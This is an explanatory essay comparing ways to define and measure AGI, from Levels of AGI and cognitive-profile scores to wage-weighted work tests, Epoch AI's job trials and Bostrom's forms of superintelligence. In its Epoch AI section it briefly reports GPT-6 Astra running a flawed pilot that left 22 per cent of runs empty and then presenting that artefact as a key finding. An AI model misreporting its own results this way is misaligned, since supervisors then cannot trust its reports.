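Anyone who sets a test of this kind has to guess what the task requires, and experts have guessed badly. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also warned that the trick might be a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, and chess engines proved them right. MIRI's other example is the driverless car, which a researcher in the 1960s might have taken as proof of AGI.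 But Google's early cars used precise maps of almost every road they would drive on.

Such tests are better at showing that a system is not an AGI than that it is one. Marcus proposed five tasks for an AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may mean a system is not an AGI, but passing all of them does not prove that it is.

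### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a scale rather than a test. Their framework, Levels of AGI, grades systems by level of performance and separately classifies them as narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
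|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso (now "Exceptional") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
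| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so strength in a few does not raise it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classified the models as Emerging AGI overall.

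To count as AGI on this scale, a machine must have some metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help. It need not think as people do, be conscious or have a body, though Morris and colleagues accept that physical skills would make it more general. It qualifies by what it can do, not by what people use it for, so a machine that could do a job still counts even if the law bars it from that job.

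The framework has a separate scale for autonomy, on which AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or an agent that acts alone. Greater capability makes the later roles possible, but people still choose among them. The owner of a perfect self-driving car might still drive it for pleasure or to teach a learner. The framework therefore differs from the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, which made autonomous self-control a condition of AGI.

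Morris and colleagues argue that a scale of AGI levels can accommodate rival definitions. They place the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs at the Emerging level, and OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, at the Exceptional level. They consider Competent AGI the best match for most other definitions, including Legg's.

But they propose no benchmark, so nobody can use the framework alone to grade a machine. They leave open which tasks make a system general, whether some are required, and what share of them it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, since people are inconsistent too. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, because no fixed list could cover everything a general intelligence can do.

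### Generality in degrees

Levels of AGI has five grades of performance above "No AI" but only two columns for generality. A Go program and a fully self-driving car both go in the narrow column, although driving involves many more kinds of task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the framework a valuable starting point and reply that generality itself comes in degrees. Their scale runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5:

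- G.1 is mastery of a single task. AlphaGo is at this grade.
- G.2 is mastery of a set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving a Waymo car.
- G.3 is success in several domains that call on different abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could use a web browser, both belong here.
- G.4 is success in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5 is success in all of them.

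They also grade autonomy separately, as Morris and colleagues do. Their results support this choice, since the Waymo car is more autonomous than either language model but less general.

The finer scale is better for describing systems, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want it for forecasting a system's effects, for which a yes or no is too crude. But it still relies on thresholds, because "mastery" and "success" each imply an unstated standard of performance. A system's grade also depends on how finely one divides the domains. Anyone who wants to use the word AGI must still pick a point on the scale. G.4 roughly corresponds to the "most tasks" of Levels of AGI, while G.5 would exclude a machine with a single gap. Generality can be a matter of degree even if "AGI" names everything above a certain point.

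### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results, both of which *Levels of AGI* lacks. It defines an AGI as having mental skills at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The comparison is with one such adult, not the pooled knowledge of all of them, and it excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

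"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which it describes as the best-supported model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a picture for a shape at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory at least loosely.

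Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 per cent of the total score. They describe the tasks for each ability and let graders use the best tests available at the time, so that developers cannot get a full score by training a model on one known set of questions. However, two graders may disagree. The table below shows their results from 2025, and the last column compares GPT-5's marks with the maximum for each part.

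| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture and current affairs |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | – |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Half of induction; working out an unstated rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Sounds; most of images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
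| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | All 4 points for not making things up; some fluency |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Visual reasoning and scanning; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement; some voice quality |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because the version Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not take in images or sound. The zeros for memory storage came from tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, a grocery list, or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Another task was formatting a balance sheet to a standard that coworkers agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 knew a great deal from its training, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could not add to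 that knowledge in any lasting way.

Such an uneven set of results is called a jagged profile. Because of the gaps, Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. The totals cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, not the models of late 2026.

### What an average hides

The total is an ordinary average. If we write each of GPT-5's results as a share of the 10 points available, the average is

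(0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.57

In an average, a point gained anywhere is as good as a point gained anywhere else, so full marks in mathematics make up for having no memory. A geometric mean multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

The zero for memory storage cancels out the other scores. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

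The geometric mean also has faults. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on it, so it shows no progress between them. If GPT-5 had earned a single point out of 10 for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49 per cent, while its ordinary average would have risen only from 57 to 58 per cent. When a score is near zero, the geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how strictly someone graded that one test.

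Setting a minimum for each ability also prevents strengths from covering for weaknesses. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The system reaches a level only if its score in every family clears that level's threshold. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets similar requirements with specific numbers. For example, its level for self-improving AI requires measurable improvement in at least one domain for seven days in a row. Both scales make self-improvement part of AGI, which goes well beyond matching people.

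Which rule is right depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Developers often give a model a very long text because it can't store new memories, or connect it to a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long texts take a lot of computation and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience. If they are right, the average is too high a score for these models. But someone who judges machines by what they can do would find it hard to distinguish a workaround that succeeded for months at a time from the ability it replaced.

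The total also depends on how cognition is divided into abilities. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 earned only 8 of the 30 points available for them. If memory counted as one of eight equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

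In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that assesses ten cognitive faculties without adding them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell's team expects a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but says researchers still have to show this.

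The evaluation would go as follows:

1. Examiners give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party checks them. They should ideally be private, so that the system cannot have met the answers in training.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample is representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
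3. For each faculty, the examiners work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues' 2026 list differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 list in ways that would change the result. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the 2025 score but is not a faculty in the 2026 list. Speed makes up another tenth of the 2025 score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it partly depends on hardware and networks, and propose measuring it alongside every faculty instead. Only the 2026 list includes attention and metacognition as separate faculties.

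Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking sound comparisons with people. Their own paper illustrates its method only with three imaginary systems. Good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so Burnell and colleagues launched a public contest to design some, with $200,000 in prizes.

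### Which people

The three frameworks set different human standards. Levels of AGI compares a system only with people who have the skill in question, so examiners would judge its English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. A model that translates Finnish better than 40 per cent of the people who know Finnish would fall short of the Competent level at this task. But it would be above the 99th percentile in a representative sample of American adults, because hardly any of them know Finnish.

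Comparing a system with skilled people makes sense for anyone deciding whether to rely on it, because the alternative to a machine translator is a human translator rather than an untrained person. Over many tasks, though, this comparison sets a standard that no individual meets, so a Competent AGI would have the breadth of a whole workforce. Nobody matches the median Finnish translator, the median tax lawyer, the median chess player and their equivalents across most human skills.

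Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult is more demanding than it sounds, because a score of 100 per cent on their scale requires mastery of every area they test. One of their sample questions requires integral calculus, and others concern rhythm and musical pitch, so many graduates would score below 100 per cent.

The representative sample avoids both problems but creates another. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the sample median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample, but this is true only for each faculty separately. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all ten, so a system just above the median on each would match only about a thousandth of people on all of them. Human abilities are related, so the true share is larger, but it would reach half only if everyone below the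 median on one faculty were also below it on the other nine.

A system would need to be at the 95th percentile in each of the ten abilities to be sure of matching half the sample in all of them. At most 5 per cent of people would then surpass it in any one ability, so at most 50 per cent would surpass it in one or more. A system at the 99th percentile in every ability, the strongest of the three hypothetical profiles described in the text, would match at least 90 per cent of people in all ten. Being average in every ability is therefore a different standard from being as able as the average person, and the gap between the two grows with the number of abilities.

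### Whether human tests are valid for machines

Chollet's point about skill at chess also applies to psychological tests. A large vocabulary is a sign of general ability in a person, but not in a machine that has trained on dictionaries. Morris and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether each human test is suitable for computers before using it. Burnell and colleagues list related problems: a task may fail to isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure, the answers may have leaked into the training data, and the same system may answer the same question very differently from one try to the next.

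The statistics behind the human tests don't transfer easily to AI either. Psychologists infer the g factor from correlations between people's test scores. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, whose abilities would also be correlated because extra hardware would improve many of them at once. It would still be poor at unfamiliar problems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used to train them. Either a shared general ability or a kludge with more hardware could explain that pattern.

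A machine's abilities may not divide the way a person's do. People use one mechanism to hold a telephone number in mind and another to remember their childhood, and Hendrycks and colleagues grade these as separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues avoid that distinction because it describes the human brain, and ask only how much a system can remember, how accurately and for how long. They also note that language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no person can do. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

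Tools make the comparison harder still. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools and software, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and because people will use the system as a whole. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends partly on those tools and software. If the system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving the human volunteers the same internet access makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. A test of the whole system could also give full credit for some of the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as signs of weakness.

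Human tests are still useful. A system that had no way to remember yesterday's conversation would have a real deficiency, whatever the theory behind the test. A failure on a simple task is usually easier to interpret than a success, because a success may come from memorised answers or from a method that works only on the test.

### Whether a jagged system can be human-level

AI performance remained jagged after GPT-5. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huxiu, lists results for GPT-6 Astra that range from 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which imitates office work. Wu also lists 72.6 per cent for operating a computer and 59.3 per cent for complex professional tasks. These figures are not a cognitive profile, because they don't compare the model with people on a common scale. A score of 41.4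 per cent might be poor or excellent, depending on how office workers would do on the same test.

One argument for calling an uneven machine human-level is that people are uneven too. MIRI notes that most individuals, like the Kludge AI, are bad or mediocre at most tasks and far above average at only a few. But much human unevenness comes from what people have spent their time on. A violinist who knows no chemistry could take a course in it, whereas a system that scores zero for memory storage cannot fix its other gaps by study, because it cannot retain what it learns. Uneven acquired skills are therefore compatible with being human-level, but it is much harder to justify calling a system human-level if it cannot learn or remember.

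The same machine could still be rated differently under the two frameworks. Suppose it performs at the 99th percentile in nine of DeepMind's faculties and at the 10th in social cognition. Under Levels of AGI it might qualify as Exceptional, if most of the chosen tasks and all of the compulsory ones needed little social skill. Under Burnell and colleagues' framework it has a significant weakness and cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A hospital would find the first description more useful if it wanted the machine to read scans, but would need the second if it wanted the machine to talk to patients.

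If AGI requires at least human-level performance in every ability, the first machine to qualify would be "human-level" only in the last ability to reach that standard, and would probably be far above it in many others. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics when it had none for memory storage, and developers are unlikely to hold back a model's strengths while they work on its weaknesses.

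## AGI as the ability to do economically valuable work

Under the economic definition, a machine is AGI if it can do most of the work that people do for pay. This is a more direct measure of what a machine can do in practice than a cognitive profile. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already close to the economic one, since it depended on whether a machine could take a person's place in a factory or an army.

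The case for judging AGI by the work it can do is strong. Paid work leaves results that other people can inspect. An editor can tell whether a report is fit to publish without a theory of how its author's mind works. People also pay for work because the result matters to them, unlike the solution to a grid puzzle. Most jobs mix memory, planning, judgement and dealing with other people, so a serious gap in any of these tends to spoil the work. A system that works around a gap and still gets the job done receives full credit. Work is also what most people care about when they ask about AGI, because it determines their income. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question is now whether AI can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think, partly because some doubters will never accept that a machine thinks. The RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence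 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adopted a work-based definition because it emphasises measurable performance.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs from an American employment database. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The institute notes that the housekeeping cleaner's job alone includes everything in the coffee test.

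Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." No single human does all of them, however, and MIRI, which suggests turning the test into a list of vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence, doubts that any one person could pass a long list of them. Many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. It is therefore fairer to compare humans with a machine that can *learn* any of the jobs. Nilsson wanted something close to this, arguing for general-purpose systems that people could educate instead of a separate program for every occupation.

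He also changed the test. His first version required programs to perform the jobs, but he later asked only whether people had the *capability* to automate them. He wrote that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy whip manufacturing did.

### The OpenAI charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Nearly every part of this definition can be read in more than one way.

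*Highly autonomous.* A model that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check clause by clause is not highly autonomous, even if its draft is better than the lawyer's own. The charter doesn't specify how long the system must work without help, or whether it may ask questions, as any employee does. It is also unclear whether a system counts if it could work alone but its owner insists on approving each step. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes the definition without "highly", which weakens the requirement.

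"Outperform" in OpenAI's definition could refer to quality, speed or cost, and these often conflict. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Astra outperforms Sol in both score and speed. Whether it outperforms an office worker depends on how often the worker would succeed, how long the worker would take and what each costs. Sarma and colleagues require only work "at or above human level", so a machine that equalled people would satisfy their definition but not OpenAI's.

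Fletcher and Khan point out that AI could be compared with the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person, a human average, or many people together. For work, the natural comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, as in Levels of AGI.

OpenAI's charter makes no exception for physical work, so read literally, it requires AGI to have a robot body or at least be able to control one. Many people now leave physical work out of the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts in the majority of intellectual work done on a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes not only physical labour but also most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. A hospital doctor, for example, writes notes on a computer but also examines patients and talks to their families.

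*Most.* This word looks harmless, but it can decide the verdict.

### How the count changes the verdict

Suppose a town has four occupations, each made up of ten equally important tasks, and a machine does some of the tasks better than the people who now do them.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total wages | Tasks the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 10 of 10 |
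| Bookkeeper | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | 8 of 10 |
| Receptionist | 20 | $30,000 | $0.6 million | 7 of 10 |
| Cleaner | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | 1 of 10 |

Whether the machine outperforms people at most of the town's work depends on what one counts:

- By task, it does 26 of 40, or 65 per cent, so it qualifies.
- By occupation, it can take over one complete job of the four, or 25 per cent, so it does not.
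- By worker, that job employs 20 people of 100, or 20 per cent, so again it does not.
- By wage bill, the same job accounts for $3.0 million of $5.8 million, or about 52 per cent, so it qualifies.

Even with the cleaners left out because their work is physical, the machine would still fall short by occupation and by worker, because it would cover only a third of each. But if it then learned the bookkeepers' last two tasks, it would qualify by all four measures.

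The difference between counting people and counting wages is large in real economies too. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) reports 1.7 million software engineers with a median salary of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs at $70,000. There are about five times as many engineers as writers, but at those salaries they earn about nine times as much in total, roughly $226 billion against $25 billion. This gives AI companies a reason to work on coding first, and it means that a definition of AGI based on wages will tend to be met earlier than one based on the number of workers.

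Counting by task has a different weakness, which is that the count can include tasks AI only helps people do. Economists often estimate which tasks are "exposed" to AI, usually from written descriptions of the tasks rather than by watching AI attempt them. Newspapers may report the result as the share of work that AI can do. According to GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, one such study counted a task as exposed if a system like ChatGPT could double the productivity of the worker doing it. That worker is still doing the task, so a high exposure figure is not evidence of AGI in OpenAI's sense.

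### Tests made from professional and freelance work

Since 2025, several organisations have given AI systems samples of paid work and asked experts to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Others in the same occupation compared an AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 on the same measure.

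The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Each project comes with the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. That figure describes only the systems of autumn 2025, but it can be compared with the GDPval results because the two tests appeared within weeks of each other. Each GDPval task is well specified and requires one piece of work. A freelance project can require many files that fit together, and a single corrupt or missing file may make the whole delivery worthless. A model can therefore match experts at most tasks in an occupation long before it can complete whole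 projects in that occupation.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject the idea that a test's tasks should represent the economy. Their November 2026 test has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks are already not valuable enough to justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2, so testing it on them shows little about progress. This approach makes sense for buyers of expensive models, but a system could get full marks on GDPx and still be unable to do most economically valuable work, because the test leaves most of that work out.

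Studies differ as much in their standard for a pass as in their choice of tasks. AI CERTs' *MIT AI Study Signals Predictable Workplace Automation* describes a study with more than 17,000 human evaluations of text tasks. Evaluators marked work as "minimally sufficient" if a manager would not need to edit it, and the average pass rate rose from 50 per cent in mid-2024 towards 65 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also arrived at a figure of 65 per cent in 2026, but its figure meant that every piece of work had failed.

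### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and periodically testing how well AI does them. He tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI agents failed all of them. According to gu-log, they did worst at moving an article from Google Docs to two websites, which mostly involves copying, pasting and formatting.

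Epoch AI expanded this into a larger test in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then graded the work against the standards they apply to colleagues.

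The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier standards. Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about those models' abilities. A supervisor would have to catch that mistake and have the experiment rerun. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, whereas a staff designer produced a simple one.

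*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a second report, followed on 17 November. It found that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. The six included the top two models on the group's own index, which combines results from ordinary benchmarks.

This is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because Epoch AI is one small organisation with demanding standards and its tasks don't represent the economy. The October design also didn't allow the questions and corrections that a new employee would get. Most importantly, Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Since only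 tasks that AI fails stay on the list, the number of tasks removed will be more informative than the results on those that remain.

### Five stages and transformative AI

OpenAI has also used a scale that doesn't count jobs. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages of progress:

1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
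3. agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf
4. innovators, which can help to invent things
5. organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation

The stages describe roles more than levels of ability, and AI does not have to reach them in order. In 2026, models were contributing new mathematical proofs, a fourth-stage ability, while failing at office tasks that a competent third-stage agent should manage. The fifth stage also differs from the charter's definition of AGI, because a system that could run an entire insurance company would have reached that stage but might be useless in a hospital.

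"Transformative AI" is a more radical alternative because it is defined by AI's effect on the world and sets no required abilities. Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A set of narrow systems that multiplied the pace of scientific discovery could be transformative without being an AGI, while a machine that could do every job would not be transformative if its owner never put it to use. The term is useful for discussing consequences, but nobody can apply it with confidence until those consequences have begun.

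Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI but measures it by work. Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. Mann considers AI transformative once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, which is the wage-bill count. He therefore uses Karnofsky's term to measure ability, since an agent could pass the test before the economy changed.

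### Earnings, moving targets and unpaid abilities

Web search engines are narrow products that retrieve more facts than any person can recall and earn billions from advertising, yet hardly anyone calls them AGI. This is a decisive objection to using income as the measure, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when they tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The objection does not apply to OpenAI's charter, because the charter's definition requires most economically valuable work, and search is only one kind. However, a large enough collection of narrow programs, one for each occupation, could meet that definition. Anyone who thinks such a collection lacks general intelligence has to add Nilsson's requirement that the system be able to learn new jobs.

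Economically valuable work also changes over time, which is harder to deal with. Most Americans worked in farming in 1800, and machines now do most of what they did by hand. Judged against the jobs of 1800, agricultural machinery would go a long way towards outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Nobody regards a combine harvester as a step towards AGI, because people moved on to other jobs. The same thing could happen again. Suppose that, in the town described above, competition from the machine halves the programmers' pay. Their share of the wage bill falls from 52 to about 35 per cent, and the machine no longer does most of the work by value, although it is as capable as before.

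A fixed list of jobs and wages from a particular year would solve this problem, but it would become less relevant each year. It would also miss changes in how people organise the work. The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of repeating what people did in it, so we may learn nothing about its usefulness by measuring its human-level abilities. Online booking, for example, replaced much of what travel agents did without holding conversations with customers.

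Licensing laws, habit and customers' preferences can delay the adoption of machines that are able to do the work. AI Impacts (2014) notes that a few diners would always want a human waiter, and concludes that requiring machines to replace people in *all* economically useful skills would be too strict. People might still have jobs even if a machine were better at everything. The Foresight Institute cites comparative advantage, under which the more productive party gains by concentrating on what it does best and trading for the rest. Employment figures are therefore a poor test of AGI, and Nilsson was right to ask about the capability to automate. But slow adoption can also be a sign that the ability is missing. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact has trailed its benchmark scores because work that meets two-thirds of the standard still needs a person to check and repair it.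 Researchers have to test machines on the work itself to tell the two explanations apart.

The definition also leaves out unpaid activities, such as raising one's own children or maintaining a friendship for decades. Many unpaid activities have paid counterparts, though, so the definition still covers some of the abilities they require. Nilsson's list includes home health aide and family counsellor, and a machine that did those jobs well would have much of what a good relative needs. But these abilities count for little if jobs are weighted by wages, because care work is badly paid. A machine could therefore qualify as an AGI through programming, finance and law while being unable to look after a toddler for an afternoon.

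## Superintelligence and the upper edge of the term

A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would already be superhuman at much of what it did. At some level beyond that, people call such a machine a superintelligence rather than an AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

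The idea is about fifty years older than the book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

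Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

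I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except writing comedy would not be ultraintelligent, but it could be a superintelligence, because Bostrom requires it to excel in only "virtually all" domains. Both definitions require a wide margin over humans. "Levels of AGI" requires only that a Superhuman system do better than everyone, so a machine slightly ahead of the best person at every task would reach that level without meeting Bostrom's definition.

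### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, summarises one of them, speed superintelligence, as a system that could do what a human does, but faster. A person whose thinking ran a thousand times faster could do about 2.7 years of thinking in a day. But a one-minute wait for a colleague's answer would feel like nearly 17 hours, and a week-long laboratory experiment would seem to last 19 years. The advantage would therefore be greatest in work that needs only thought, such as proving a theorem, and much smaller in work that depends on experiments or on other people.

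The simplest example of speed superintelligence would be a brain emulation on fast enough hardware. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. An emulation would gain far less than that, however, because a computer needs many cycles to update a model of 86 billion neurons.

A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that its overall performance must far exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This excludes existing companies and universities, although they also combine many minds. If a lawyer would need a thousand days to search an archive of contracts for a particular clause, a thousand copies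 of an equally able machine could share out the pages and finish in a day. They would help much less with a long proof where each step depends on the one before. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times sooner. Better organisation can also help, for example by dividing up work that seemed indivisible.

Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee with a thousand extra years, or a thousand companions, would still not draft a contract, because it lacks the necessary language and long-term planning. A quality superintelligence could similarly do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice.

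*Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether quality superintelligence is distinct from speed superintelligence. With pencil and paper, a person can carry out the steps of any computer program, and so can in principle solve any problem that a computer can solve. A quality superintelligence might then be only a much faster way to get the same answers. But at one step a second, a program of a trillion steps would take a person about 32,000 years. The person would also need to be given the program, because being able to follow a method doesn't mean being able to find it. Bostrom's definition concerns what people can do in practice, and there the distinction holds.

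### One stage or two

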